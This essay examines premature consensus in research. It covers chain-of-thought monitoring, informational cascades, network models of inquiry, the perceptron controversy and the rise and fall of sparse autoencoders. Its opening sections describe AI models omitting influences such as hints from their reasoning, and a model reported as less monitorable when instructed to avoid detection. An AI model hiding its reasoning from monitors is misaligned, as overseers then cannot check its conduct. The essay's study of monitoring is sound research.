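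Their objection is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it is less helpful to someone reading the text to find out whether a model is cheating. If a model chose C because of the note, an account of its reasoning that omits the note leaves out what that reader most needs to know, even if the rest is accurate.

### Is the text useful anyway?

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agrees that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But it asks whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR suggests thinking of the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for tasks requiring memory or planning than as a model's account of itself.

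The hint test might understate how faithful chains of thought are, because a model can use the note "the answer is C" without writing anything down. If the note gave the answer as the result of a long calculation, the model would probably have to do the calculation in its chain of thought, where a reader could see it. METR reran versions of Anthropic's tests with hints of varying difficulty. According to the summary in PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, models were almost always faithful about the steps when using the hint required written reasoning. METR also built a detector that could often tell that a model had used a hint even when the chain of thought didn't mention it.

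METR's results do not contradict the earlier ones. Chains of thought still leave out simple influences on an answer, and one such influence may be enough to bias a hiring decision. But a complicated plan to cause harm would probably take a lot of reasoning, which is more likely to show up in the text. In mid-2025 Tomek Korbak and many co-authors, several of them from OpenAI, took a similar position. Gizmodo reports that they considered the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems.

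The revival therefore came mainly from researchers asking a different question, with new experiments as support. More capable models also contributed, because models that reason at length produce more text for a reader to examine.

The field probably never rejected chain-of-thought monitoring. METR wrote that people often used the unfaithfulness results to conclude that chains of thought were useless for monitoring, but METR was describing a view it opposed. Other evidence suggests that researchers trusted chains of thought too much. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable. The proportion was higher in medicine, at 16 of 42 papers. Some researchers had become sceptical, but many others continued to treat chains of thought as explanations despite the 2023 results.

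### The setback of September 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths. The decrease therefore doesn't seem to come simply from Astra writing less.

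The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in text that appears to be about something else. It still wants to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, but concludes that developers also need other ways to check a model's alignment.

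The design of future models could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts in the article feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, though they were not necessarily saying that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

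METR's case from 2025 depends on tasks that a model cannot do without writing down its reasoning. There are fewer such tasks for models that can do more without writing, so METR's findings may not hold for 2026 models. Developers would have to repeat the tests on each new model to find out.

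## Why might a research community agree too early?

A research community can settle on a poor answer even if all its members are sensible and honest. Economists, philosophers and sociologists have proposed several explanations, which make different assumptions about what researchers know and want. Many of the explanations come from simple mathematical models, which can show how early agreement might happen but not how often it does.

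### Copying earlier choices

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) studies people who face the same choice one after another. Suppose doctors decide in turn whether to adopt a new operation, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old treatment. Each doctor has private evidence, perhaps from a few patients, that points to the right answer 60% of the time. Doctors can see what earlier doctors chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. A doctor who thinks the two options are equally good tosses a coin.

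Say the operation really is better. The first doctor follows her own evidence, so she adopts it with probability 0.6. The second can infer her evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. The possible results after two doctors are

$$P(\text{both adopt}) = 0.6 \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.48,$$

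$$P(\text{both reject}) = 0.4 \times (0.4 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.28,$$

and a probability of 0.24 that they choose differently.

If both adopt, the third doctor should adopt too, even if her own evidence is against it. Two adoptions have probability 0.48 if the operation is better and 0.28 if it is worse. Multiplying each by the probability of her contrary evidence gives $0.48 \times 0.4 = 0.192$ if it is better and $0.28 \times 0.6 = 0.168$ if it is worse, which still slightly favours the operation. The fourth doctor knows that the third would have adopted regardless, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and also adopts, as does everyone after him. Bikhchandani and his coauthors call this an informational cascade. Two rejections start a cascade in the other direction.

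If the first two doctors choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third doctor is in the same position as the first. This rarely goes on for long. The chance that no cascade has started after ten doctors is $0.24^5$, or less than 0.1%. The chance of ending up in the wrong cascade is therefore

$$\frac{0.28}{0.48 + 0.28} \approx 0.37.$$

A long line of doctors ends up right about 63% of the time, hardly better than one doctor deciding alone. If 25 doctors instead voted according to their private evidence, the majority would be right about 85% of the time. Copying gives a doctor in the line the best chance of being right, but it stops her evidence from reaching anyone else.

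Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on the evidence of the first few people, however many join later. Suppose two doctors adopt an operation, a thousand more follow, and then somebody publishes a result against it that is as reliable as one doctor's private evidence. The next doctor again compares 0.192 with 0.168. If her own evidence is also against the operation, she now rejects it. The model therefore predicts that opinion can reverse suddenly for little apparent reason. It also suggests that a little public evidence can make a correct cascade much more likely. With private evidence that is right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth person is in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of ten public results per thousand people raises this to 0.98.

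A group can even do worse if its best-informed member chooses first. If her evidence is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second person should copy her, and the group never uses anyone else's evidence. For a similar reason, the economists suggest that a doctor giving a second opinion should perhaps not hear the first.

The model's main medical example is tonsillectomy. For decades, surgeons more or less routinely removed the tonsils of millions of children without support from controlled studies. In 1938 the rate was half the national average in some parts of England and three times the average in others. The model predicts local agreement on weak evidence, but differences in training could produce the same pattern, and nobody knows what private evidence the doctors had.

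The model fits science less well, because scientists publish their evidence as well as acting on it. In a version where people can see all the earlier evidence, a wrong consensus eventually corrects itself. Bikhchandani and colleagues reply that scientific theories can still spread by cascade, because nobody has time to check the evidence for all of them. The model's result also depends on people having only a few options, because an all-or-nothing choice hides how confident someone is. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Lee showing that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, the group generally converges on the right one.

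### When everyone hears the bad news

Sharing evidence would prevent wrong cascades, but it can create another problem. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), describes four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

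Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it, each with a result that is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse. If the researchers share these results, their probabilities that it is better fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They all now think the new treatment is probably not better, so nobody tests it again, and further work on the familiar treatment can't reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have continued testing the new treatment.

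Zollman studied this problem with a model that economists call a two-armed bandit. Researchers in the model know that one option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds at a rate of either $0.5 + \varphi$ or $0.5 - \varphi$, and they can find out which only by trying it. In each round, every researcher uses the option she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs from her own results and those of the researchers she is in contact with.

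Zollman ran the simulation thousands of times with different patterns of contact. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results, while in a cycle, the researchers sit in a ring and see only their neighbours' results. Cycles found the better option more often than complete networks, but took longer. Zollman then tried every possible network of up to six researchers and found the same general trade-off between reliability and speed. With fewer contacts, a run of unlucky results misleads only part of the group, and the others keep testing, but good results also take longer to spread.

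Zollman therefore suggested that in some circumstances a community might do better if its members knew less about each other's results. He did not recommend this for science in general.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that those circumstances are quite narrow. Zollman had used success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, with each researcher making 1,000 trials per round. These rates are so close that, by a standard approximation, the better option has fewer than 500 successes, and so looks worse, in about 46% of a researcher's rounds. If its success rate were 0.525, this would happen in only about 5% of rounds.

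In groups of ten, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option's success rate was 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.525 and above. Larger groups also had less to gain from limiting contact. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle found the better option in 100% of runs and the complete network in 99.12%, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

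Zollman had written that the networks ranked in the same order whatever the success rates. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the order reversed in this model, but at many settings they found no difference between the networks. Limiting contact helps only when inquiry is hard, which happens when the options are similar, the group is small or each round produces little data. Rosenstock and colleagues also point to related models in which contact helps. If researchers often try the option they think is worse, more contact gives them more varied evidence. Contact also helps when some members are trying to persuade the others of a fixed view.

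In the original model, members who keep testing the option that looks worse protect the group from agreeing too early. Zollman later called this transient diversity, because the disagreement has to last long enough to produce good evidence and then end. In a 2010 version of the model, he got the same benefit by giving researchers stronger initial opinions, so that a few bad results didn't change their minds. But if researchers have both strong opinions and little contact, the group may never agree. The simulations in *Better than Best* suggest another way to preserve variety. Groups whose members switched to a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one they knew of.

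Rosenstock and colleagues recommend requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. They prefer remedies like this to hiding results, since it would be odd to respond to a shortage of good evidence by sharing less of it.

### Did this happen with stomach ulcers?

Zollman's followers often illustrate the danger with research on peptic ulcers. The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, which Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered in the 1980s, causes most of these ulcers. In the usual story, researchers had taken the bacterial explanation seriously until 1954, when the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. He had used a stain unsuitable for detecting the bacterium. His study supposedly persuaded everyone to work on stomach acid instead, and it took them three decades to discover the mistake.

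Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there was much bacterial research for Palmer's study to stop. They searched English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Of the 162 they analysed, only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The string "acid" appeared in 145. Most researchers seem to have abandoned the bacterial explanation well before Palmer's study.

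Scientists had several reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. Doctors could reduce stomach acid, and cutting the nerve that controls it seemed to work. Many also blamed stress, especially after ulcers rose sharply among soldiers in the Second World War. The sample of papers leaves out those in other languages and some that its compilers couldn't get, but if many scientists had been studying a bacterial cause, it would probably include more of their work.

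Radomski and colleagues still call the abandonment premature, and argue only that it does not show the harm of too much communication and that a better historical example may be hard to find. A widely read study also has more critics, so a flawed result is likely to be disputed. A warning about the stain had already appeared in a 1940 study, which Palmer cited. Zollman's mechanism is therefore possible, but the case most often used to illustrate it is probably not an example of it.

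### Credit and the division of labour

The researchers in Zollman's model always work on whatever they think is best. According to Zollman, the philosophers Philip Kitcher (1990) and Michael Strevens (2003) both argue that giving credit to whoever succeeds first leads some researchers, out of ambition, to work on something else.

In a hypothetical case, nine chemists want to make a drug. Method A has a 60% chance of working and method B has a 30% chance, and at most one method will work. One chemist is enough to make the drug if the method works, but everyone using that method has an equal chance of finishing first and getting the credit. If all nine choose method A, the community has a 60% chance of getting the drug.

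Each of them then has a $0.6/9 \approx 0.067$ chance of the credit. A chemist who moves to B would have it to herself, with a 0.3 chance. Others have a reason to follow until there are six on A and three on B, because at that point

$$\frac{0.6}{6} = \frac{0.3}{3} = 0.1,$$

and nobody gains by moving. The community's chance of getting the drug has risen to 90%, although each chemist was only pursuing her own credit.

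Changing the rewards can make the chemists all choose the same method again. Suppose a funder gives full credit to everyone who worked on the successful method. A is then worth 0.6 to each chemist and B 0.3, however many people choose them, so all nine choose A. The same may happen under the original rewards if B has no chance of success until three chemists work on it. A chemist who switches to B alone then has no chance of credit, so all nine may stay on A, even though three who switched together would each raise their chance of credit from 0.067 to 0.1.

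Competition for credit therefore spreads people across methods when a small group can make progress on a method and being one of only a few working on it brings more credit. Even then, the split may not be the best one for the community. In the first version of the example, one chemist per method would have been enough, and the other seven could have worked on something else.

Zollman objects that this solution requires some scientists, hoping for a large reward, to work on theories they believe are wrong. That seems less troubling given Laudan's distinction between pursuing an idea and accepting it, since a chemist can try method B while saying openly that it will probably fail. In practice, though, scientists don't know the probabilities, and if they all underestimate B in the same way, too few will try it whatever the reward.

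### Bandwagons

People may also join a popular approach because its popularity makes it easier to use. In 1988 the sociologist Joan Fujimura published a study of how cancer researchers took up molecular biology. A theory that certain normal genes can change and cause cancer had spread together with standard techniques for working with DNA, which laboratories could apply to problems they already cared about without inventing their own methods. Fujimura called the resulting movement a bandwagon, in which large numbers of people and laboratories commit their resources to one approach.

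A bandwagon can form without anyone copying others' beliefs, because a technique becomes more useful as more laboratories adopt it. Suppliers sell the materials for it, students learn it, and colleagues can help when it fails. Economists call such gains payoff externalities. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this kind of conformity becomes harder to break as more people join, whereas a cascade can stay fragile however large it grows.

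Suppose ten laboratories use an established technique, which is worth 5 to each of them, plus 1 for every other laboratory that uses it. Each gets $5 + 9 = 14$. A new technique is worth 8, plus 1 for every other user. If all ten switched, each would get $8 + 9 = 17$, but a laboratory that switched alone would get only 8. They may all stay with the old technique even if they all know the new one is better, so publishing more evidence would not help. They would need a way to switch together, or a new technique that works with the old tools.

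Fujimura explains how a research programme can grow quickly without everyone first judging it the best. A programme that grows through such a bandwagon can still be a good choice. Changes in genes do cause cancer, and standard techniques helped many laboratories study them.

### The perceptron controversy

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify its inputs from examples. The simplest version uses the same formula as a linear probe and answers "yes" when the total is above zero. The project attracted excitement and fierce criticism. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical proofs about what such machines cannot do.

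One of the difficult tasks was parity, which means deciding whether an odd number of inputs are switched on. With two inputs, the answer should be "yes" if exactly one is on. The simplest perceptron would need weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$w_1 + b > 0, \quad w_2 + b > 0, \quad b \le 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. They can't both be true, so no amount of training will help.

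A middle layer solves the problem. One middle unit switches on if at least one input is on, and another only if both are. The final unit subtracts the second from the first, giving 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. But the training examples give only the correct final answer, not what the middle units should do, and researchers in the 1960s had no good general method for training such networks. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) calls this a "reverse salient", a weak part of a technology that holds back the rest.

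The proofs therefore supported at least two conclusions: that neural networks were a dead end, or that somebody needed to find a way to train networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be fruitless, but they had not proved it.

The first conclusion became the standard history, which holds that the proofs showed further progress was impossible, so researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this version resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules. Symbolic AI was becoming an institution with its own funding and authorities, and this history helped to justify it. Olazaran finds that there was considerable room among researchers for different readings of the evidence.

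The neural-network groups also stopped in different ways, and *Perceptrons* alone can't explain all of them. Olazaran's earlier history treats the groups separately. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford turned to adaptive filters, which clean up signals. The group at the Stanford Research Institute moved towards symbolic AI and robotics. Rosenblatt died in 1971.

The question reopened in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation could train the middle layers of a network. The method works backwards from the error in the final answer to calculate how each weight contributed to it. Others had discovered versions of it earlier, but now it spread quickly. Olazaran reports that the revival led people to rewrite the official history. Papert (1988) complained that the new version was a kind of fairytale in which he had been given a part. He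 admitted that he was not a neutral observer, but his complaint is a reason to be cautious about accounts that blame the whole decline on two critics.

Cascades only partly explain the decline of neural network research. Minsky and Papert published their arguments, so other researchers could check the proofs instead of guessing at the reasons for their choice. The leading groups also knew from experience how hard it was to train more layers. A cascade is more likely among people outside the field, many of whom probably avoided neural networks because of the book's reputation without working through its mathematics. But the decline lasted well over a decade, which is a long time for a cascade, since cascades are fragile.

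Zollman's model correctly assumes that people learn about an approach mainly by working on it. When the main groups left, fewer people remained who might have found a training method and shown that it worked. The groups' reason for leaving fits the model less well. They left because their methods for training several layers were inadequate, not because a run of unlucky results had misled them.

The theory of credit comes closest to Olazaran's own explanation. Symbolic AI researchers controlled much of the money and prestige, so anyone who was alone in returning to neural networks could expect little reward, like the first chemist to try a method that needs three chemists. On this account, the decline of neural network research was partly closure in McMullin's sense, because something other than evidence helped end the dispute.

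Fujimura's idea of a bandwagon fits the revival of neural networks better than their decline. Back-propagation was a standard method that psychologists, engineers and computer scientists could each apply to their own problems, which gave them a reason to take up neural networks before anyone knew how much the networks could do.

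## Were these reversals premature closure or ordinary trial and error?

Several people who worked on SAEs, or warned against relying on them, have since explained what they think went wrong, and their accounts conflict. Some say it was premature closure, because researchers committed to SAEs without enough evidence and paid little attention to critics. Others say it was ordinary trial and error, because researchers tried a promising idea, tested it and adjusted.

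Premature closure and ordinary trial and error would both make SAEs popular and then less popular, so the rise and fall can't show which one happened. The two explanations differ on some other points.

| | If closure was premature | If it was trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Strong baselines | arrive late, although the tests are cheap | arrive soon after the method works on realistic models |
| Critics | get no hearing until insiders agree with them | get answers, or prompt tests |
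| Effort | goes almost entirely to one method | favours one method while rivals continue |
| Negative results | come from outsiders | come from the method's advocates too |

### How late were the tests?

The best evidence for premature closure comes from the Google DeepMind team itself. In December 2025 the team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" with SAEs and would have learned much faster by measuring progress on practical tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gives a similar account in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He says that early in 2024 the team had "pretty mediocre metrics" for how well SAEs reconstructed activations, but that it could work on improving them. He doubts that he learned much in the first half of that year.

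The team initially wanted to know whether SAEs could turn any activation into something a person can read. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it found that SAEs still worked on large models and that new designs lowered the error. But nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what an SAE with a given error could be used for. The team learned more once it asked what it could do with an SAE.

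Anthropic's comparison of SAE classifiers with ordinary ones came out in October 2024, a year after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and DeepMind's negative results followed five months later. That is quick by the standards of most sciences, but it looks slower given how little the tests would have cost. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts (2026) estimates that training the Gemma Scope SAEs again would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 in chip rental. Training them took about $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, which would take one chip 175,000 hours at $10^{14}$ operations per second. A linear probe needs only a few thousand labelled examples and very little computing, so testing the SAEs against one would have added almost nothing to the cost.

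Some of the baselines were available from the start. In the discussion that Marks joined under DeepMind's March 2025 post, a commenter recalled a 2023 project from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. The project compared several ways of finding a direction for a concept. Linear probes classified well, but their directions did not work for steering. Subtracting the average activations of one class from those of the other worked well for both. The results appeared only as one figure in a paper about something else, and the project did not test SAEs, which were just emerging. Versions of this subtraction later beat SAEs at detecting concepts in *AxBench* and at steering between languages.

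An earlier test might not have settled much, though. If an SAE for a one-layer model had lost to a probe in 2023, its supporters could reasonably have replied that the method was immature and the model tiny. The laboratories had SAEs for large models by about May 2024, and the main comparisons came out five to ten months later. DeepMind describes losing about the same amount of time. This supports the charge that the tests came late, but the delay was modest, and some of it was the time needed to run and write up a study.

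### Did anyone listen to the critics?

Critics were already warning about the lack of practical tests before the SAE papers of autumn 2023. Early that year Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, complained that interpretability papers relied on hand-picked examples and toy problems, and called for benchmarks that measure whether a method helps engineers. In August, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He also doubted that dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs, would overcome superposition.

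On 5 May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do, each with a probability, which made his criticism easy to check. When *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared later that month, he judged that it had done three of the ten. He had given those three a chance above 50% and the other seven a chance below 50%. One of the seven was finding and removing a harmful behaviour about as well as other methods could.

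Casper also scored the paper. For each item with probability $p$, it got $1-p$ points if it did the thing and $-p$ if it didn't, so the total is the number of things done minus the number expected. The total was −0.74, because he had expected about 3.7 and counted three. He said the paper had underperformed his expectations, but a shortfall of less than one item out of ten is slight. His correct prediction of which tests the paper would leave out is more impressive. One commenter thought he was too harsh, because finding out whether the method worked on a large model was valuable in itself.

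Other warnings followed that summer. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, from June 2024, praises the work but raises the concern that naming a latent after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". When the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. On 5 August, Potts wrote on Twitter that the convergence on SAEs seemed premature, since there was "no record of empirical successes" to justify neglecting other options.

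These critics had readers. Nanda and Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and led its work on SAEs, commented on one of Casper's posts from early 2023. LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the debate, later chose Charbel-Raphaël's post as one of its best of the year. Advocates also admitted that problems remained, as Olah did in "The Next Five Hurdles", an essay in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*.

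But the criticism was slow to change what people measured. Potts recalls that most negative evaluations carried little weight until influential insiders began to agree with them, and that opinion then shifted abruptly. He co-created *AxBench* and prefers a rival family of methods, so he has a stake in this account. Still, the DeepMind team partly supports it. When the team explained its change of approach in December 2025, it thanked Casper and others for making the same points earlier.

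Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, makes the harshest charge. Commenting on DeepMind's explanation, he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah. He already had doubts in 2021, when he deliberately left interpretability off a list of important safety problems. *SAE vs. RepE* quotes a 2025 article in which he called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" after a decade of substantial effort.

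Someone who doubts a whole field will be right whenever one of its methods disappoints, so this record is only weak evidence that people could have foreseen the trouble with SAEs in particular. Hendrycks also works on representation engineering, which competes with SAEs for attention. Another sceptic's experience counts against him. In a later review of his own post, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that he was surprised by how well SAEs had worked. His friends had tried the same general idea without success, and he concluded that he had been too confident. He still thought it unclear whether SAEs beat simpler methods. A well-informed critic could therefore see that the practical tests were missing, but could not predict their results.

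### Who published the bad news?

Smith and colleagues based their decision in March 2025 mainly on four sets of negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, one from their own work and three from other studies. Members of DeepMind's interpretability team contributed to all of them except *AxBench*. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote the unlearning study.

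This is the strongest evidence for trial and error. The team had spent most of a year on SAEs and had given the field its largest open collection of them, so it had strong reason to hope for good results. The community also rewarded the team for publishing bad ones. LessWrong's editors promoted the post partly for that reason, and partly because they thought the team had changed its mind by about the right amount. But so much of the evidence came from one circle of people that the field depended heavily on their willingness to look for problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* could name only one earlier paper with negative results on practical tasks, by Chaudhary and Geiger in 2024.

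Nobody seems to have counted how the field divided its effort, so that is harder to establish. Potts dates the peak of SAEs from 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. In those ten months, he says, people who talked about mechanistic interpretability often meant only SAEs, as if "carpentry" meant "hammers". He often met junior researchers who could not imagine another approach. But other approaches continued, including representation engineering, linear probes and Potts's own work on causal interventions. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who writes as agarriga, mentions that Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons. The group began to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations, although Sharkey had helped start SAE research.

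The two readings are easier to reconcile if we separate the question of whether SAEs worked from the question of which method an interpretability researcher should work on. Few people claimed to know that SAEs worked. Kantamneni and Engels wrote in 2025 that it was reasonable to keep working on an ambitious version of SAEs, but important to distinguish this from believing that current SAEs were great. This is the difference between pursuing an idea and accepting it, and most of the published work from 2023 and 2024 reads like pursuit. But many people, especially newcomers, seem to have treated the second question as settled in favor of SAEs. They had little evidence for that answer in mid-2024, and critics had pointed this out in print.

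Researchers therefore seem to have prematurely closed the question of where to direct their effort, for somewhat less than a year, but the question of whether SAEs work stayed open. The claim about effort depends a good deal on Potts's recollections, and a proper count of projects from those months could overturn it.

### Copying, mentors and shared tools

The theories of early agreement differ on why so many people chose SAEs, and the record supports some of them better than others.

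The idea that SAEs became popular through an informational cascade is conjecture. A cascade requires people to copy earlier choices without seeing the evidence behind them, but SAE researchers published their evidence, and anyone could browse the latents and be impressed without copying anyone. Observers agree that prestige mattered. Hendrycks points to admiration for Olah, and Potts to Anthropic's influence. agarriga, who likes SAEs, credits much of their popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of "excitable young people" he was mentoring. These are impressions, though, and the three differ on whom people were following.

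The abrupt change of opinion in 2025 looks like better evidence of a cascade, because a little public information can overturn one. But DeepMind's post reported new experiments as well as a decision, and it came within about three months of *AxBench* and the large probing study. People who changed their minds that spring may have been following DeepMind or responding to the new results, and the dates are too close together to show which.

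Zollman's model, in which a run of bad luck drives everyone away from the better option, fits less well. The bad results for SAEs came from over a hundred datasets, and many researchers kept working on SAEs, including some at Anthropic and Goodfire.

The bandwagon account has the most documentary support. Free SAEs and browsing tools had made the method easy to take up. In July 2025 Nanda told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that interpretability had better teaching materials and easier routes in than some other areas of AI safety, especially newer ones. He thought it attracted too many people, partly for those reasons and partly because it is a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that technical people find hard to resist. Nanda takes on about eight new researchers every six months through MATS, and one mentor's choice of topic can matter a lot in a field that Wiblin says grew from a handful of people to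 hundreds in five years. The tools and the mentoring are documented, but it is a plausible inference that they drew people to SAEs and away from better projects.

A bandwagon also explains why opinion could change faster than the research did. Someone with trained SAEs, working code and a half-finished paper has good reason to continue even after the method falls out of favour. Many of the 138 studies in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey date from 2025 and 2026.

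### Was the retreat an overcorrection?

agarriga thinks the field turned against SAEs too sharply. People now tell him that SAEs don't work and imply that he should do something else. He has no success of his own to defend, since SAEs did not help at all in his research on small networks. He argues that finding the concepts a model uses is the only way to understand it fully, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. He also thinks much of the engineering remains untried. For example, an SAE could use the concepts it found at earlier words to decide which latents to activate at the next one, because the model itself draws on earlier words.

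The argument only works if the goal is full understanding. DeepMind's team has stopped aiming for that, so it could accept every step of the argument and still work on something else. Even people who share the goal can doubt that SAEs are the best way to reach it, as Sharkey's group does. The middle position in replies to *SAE vs. RepE* seems easier to defend. According to one reply, applying SAEs to yet another model without a baseline is uninteresting, but it is worthwhile to fix their known faults, compare them with strong alternatives, or use them to test whether models represent concepts as directions.

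His complaint about what people say is better supported. The claim that "SAEs don't work" goes well beyond the evidence, since SAEs have helped generate hypotheses and find faults in datasets. Potts, a critic of SAEs, makes nearly the same complaint. He compares the change of mood to concluding that carpentry is useless after learning that a jigsaw is only good for cutting curves.

DeepMind's announcement may have started a second fashion, with people dropping SAEs because a prominent team had. The message became simpler as it spread. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were giving SAE research lower priority for now but would keep SAEs as a tool. agarriga, who calls the post the inflection point, remembers it as an announcement that the team was stopping work on SAEs. If a supporter of the method remembers it that way, less interested readers probably do too.

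In December 2025 the DeepMind team was still excited about SAE research aimed at exposing models that scheme against their developers, but noted that this area was "not very neglected", which suggests that researchers had not abandoned it. The reaction against SAEs therefore looks like an overcorrection in what researchers said, with much weaker evidence of one in what they worked on. Newcomers may be the exception, since they choose topics partly based on what they hear other researchers say, but nobody has published figures on what they chose after March 2025.

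### How often do established practices fail?

A single reversal looks less damning if reversals are common, as they are in medicine. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) examined ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested a practice doctors already used. About 40% found the practice to be no better than a simpler or older alternative, or worse. Slightly fewer confirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

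The 40% reversal rate can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. A high reversal rate also doesn't show that the original decisions were sound. Doctors had already treated patients with many of these practices, and better trials beforehand could have spared those patients.

Some audits in machine learning are closer to the SAE case. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods, once properly tuned, often beat six of those seven. The original papers had mostly compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one. Similarly, SAE researchers had at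 first compared probes that read a whole prompt with baselines that read only its last token.

Seven methods from one subfield don't give a base rate for all of machine learning, and no base rate exists for alignment research. But these cases make it hard to argue that interpretability researchers were unusually careless. It is fairly normal for a popular method to lose to a well-tuned baseline, which favours describing the SAE case as trial and error. It also suggests that normal research practice lets people build on weak comparisons for too long.

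### What could have caught the problem sooner?

DeepMind's main remedy is to choose a practical test early. In Nanda's version, a researcher starts from an important goal, such as stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested, and picks a measurable task that tracks the goal and can be done on today's models. The team calls this a proxy task. A task is the wrong choice if success on it wouldn't convince the researcher that the goal is closer.

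Researchers risk getting good at the proxy and forgetting the goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only notices thoughts as explicit as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every carefully planned deception. SAE researchers had already made a version of this mistake in 2024 by working to reduce reconstruction error, which was also a proxy. They already had plenty of metrics to improve, so another would have helped only if it was closer to something people wanted.

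Marks objects instead that people chose their tasks badly. He had little reason to expect even a perfect SAE to beat a linear probe at classification, so he thinks the probing results are weaker evidence about SAEs than DeepMind supposed. He would rather test interpretability where labelled data can't isolate what matters, such as whether a model reports what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. DeepMind replied that no single test had decided the matter. It said that several tests had failed, known faults had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived. A member of the team agreed that its choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions.

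Defenders of open-ended research object to judging research by its practical uses. Richard Ngo, replying to Charbel-Raphaël in 2023, argued that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy that way, and that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. He made a similar objection to DeepMind's new approach in 2025, using Newton and Darwin as examples. Another critic of the approach fears that people will judge research on a model's internals against simply prompting the model, which is faster. The projects that survive would then be the ones that improve a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works.

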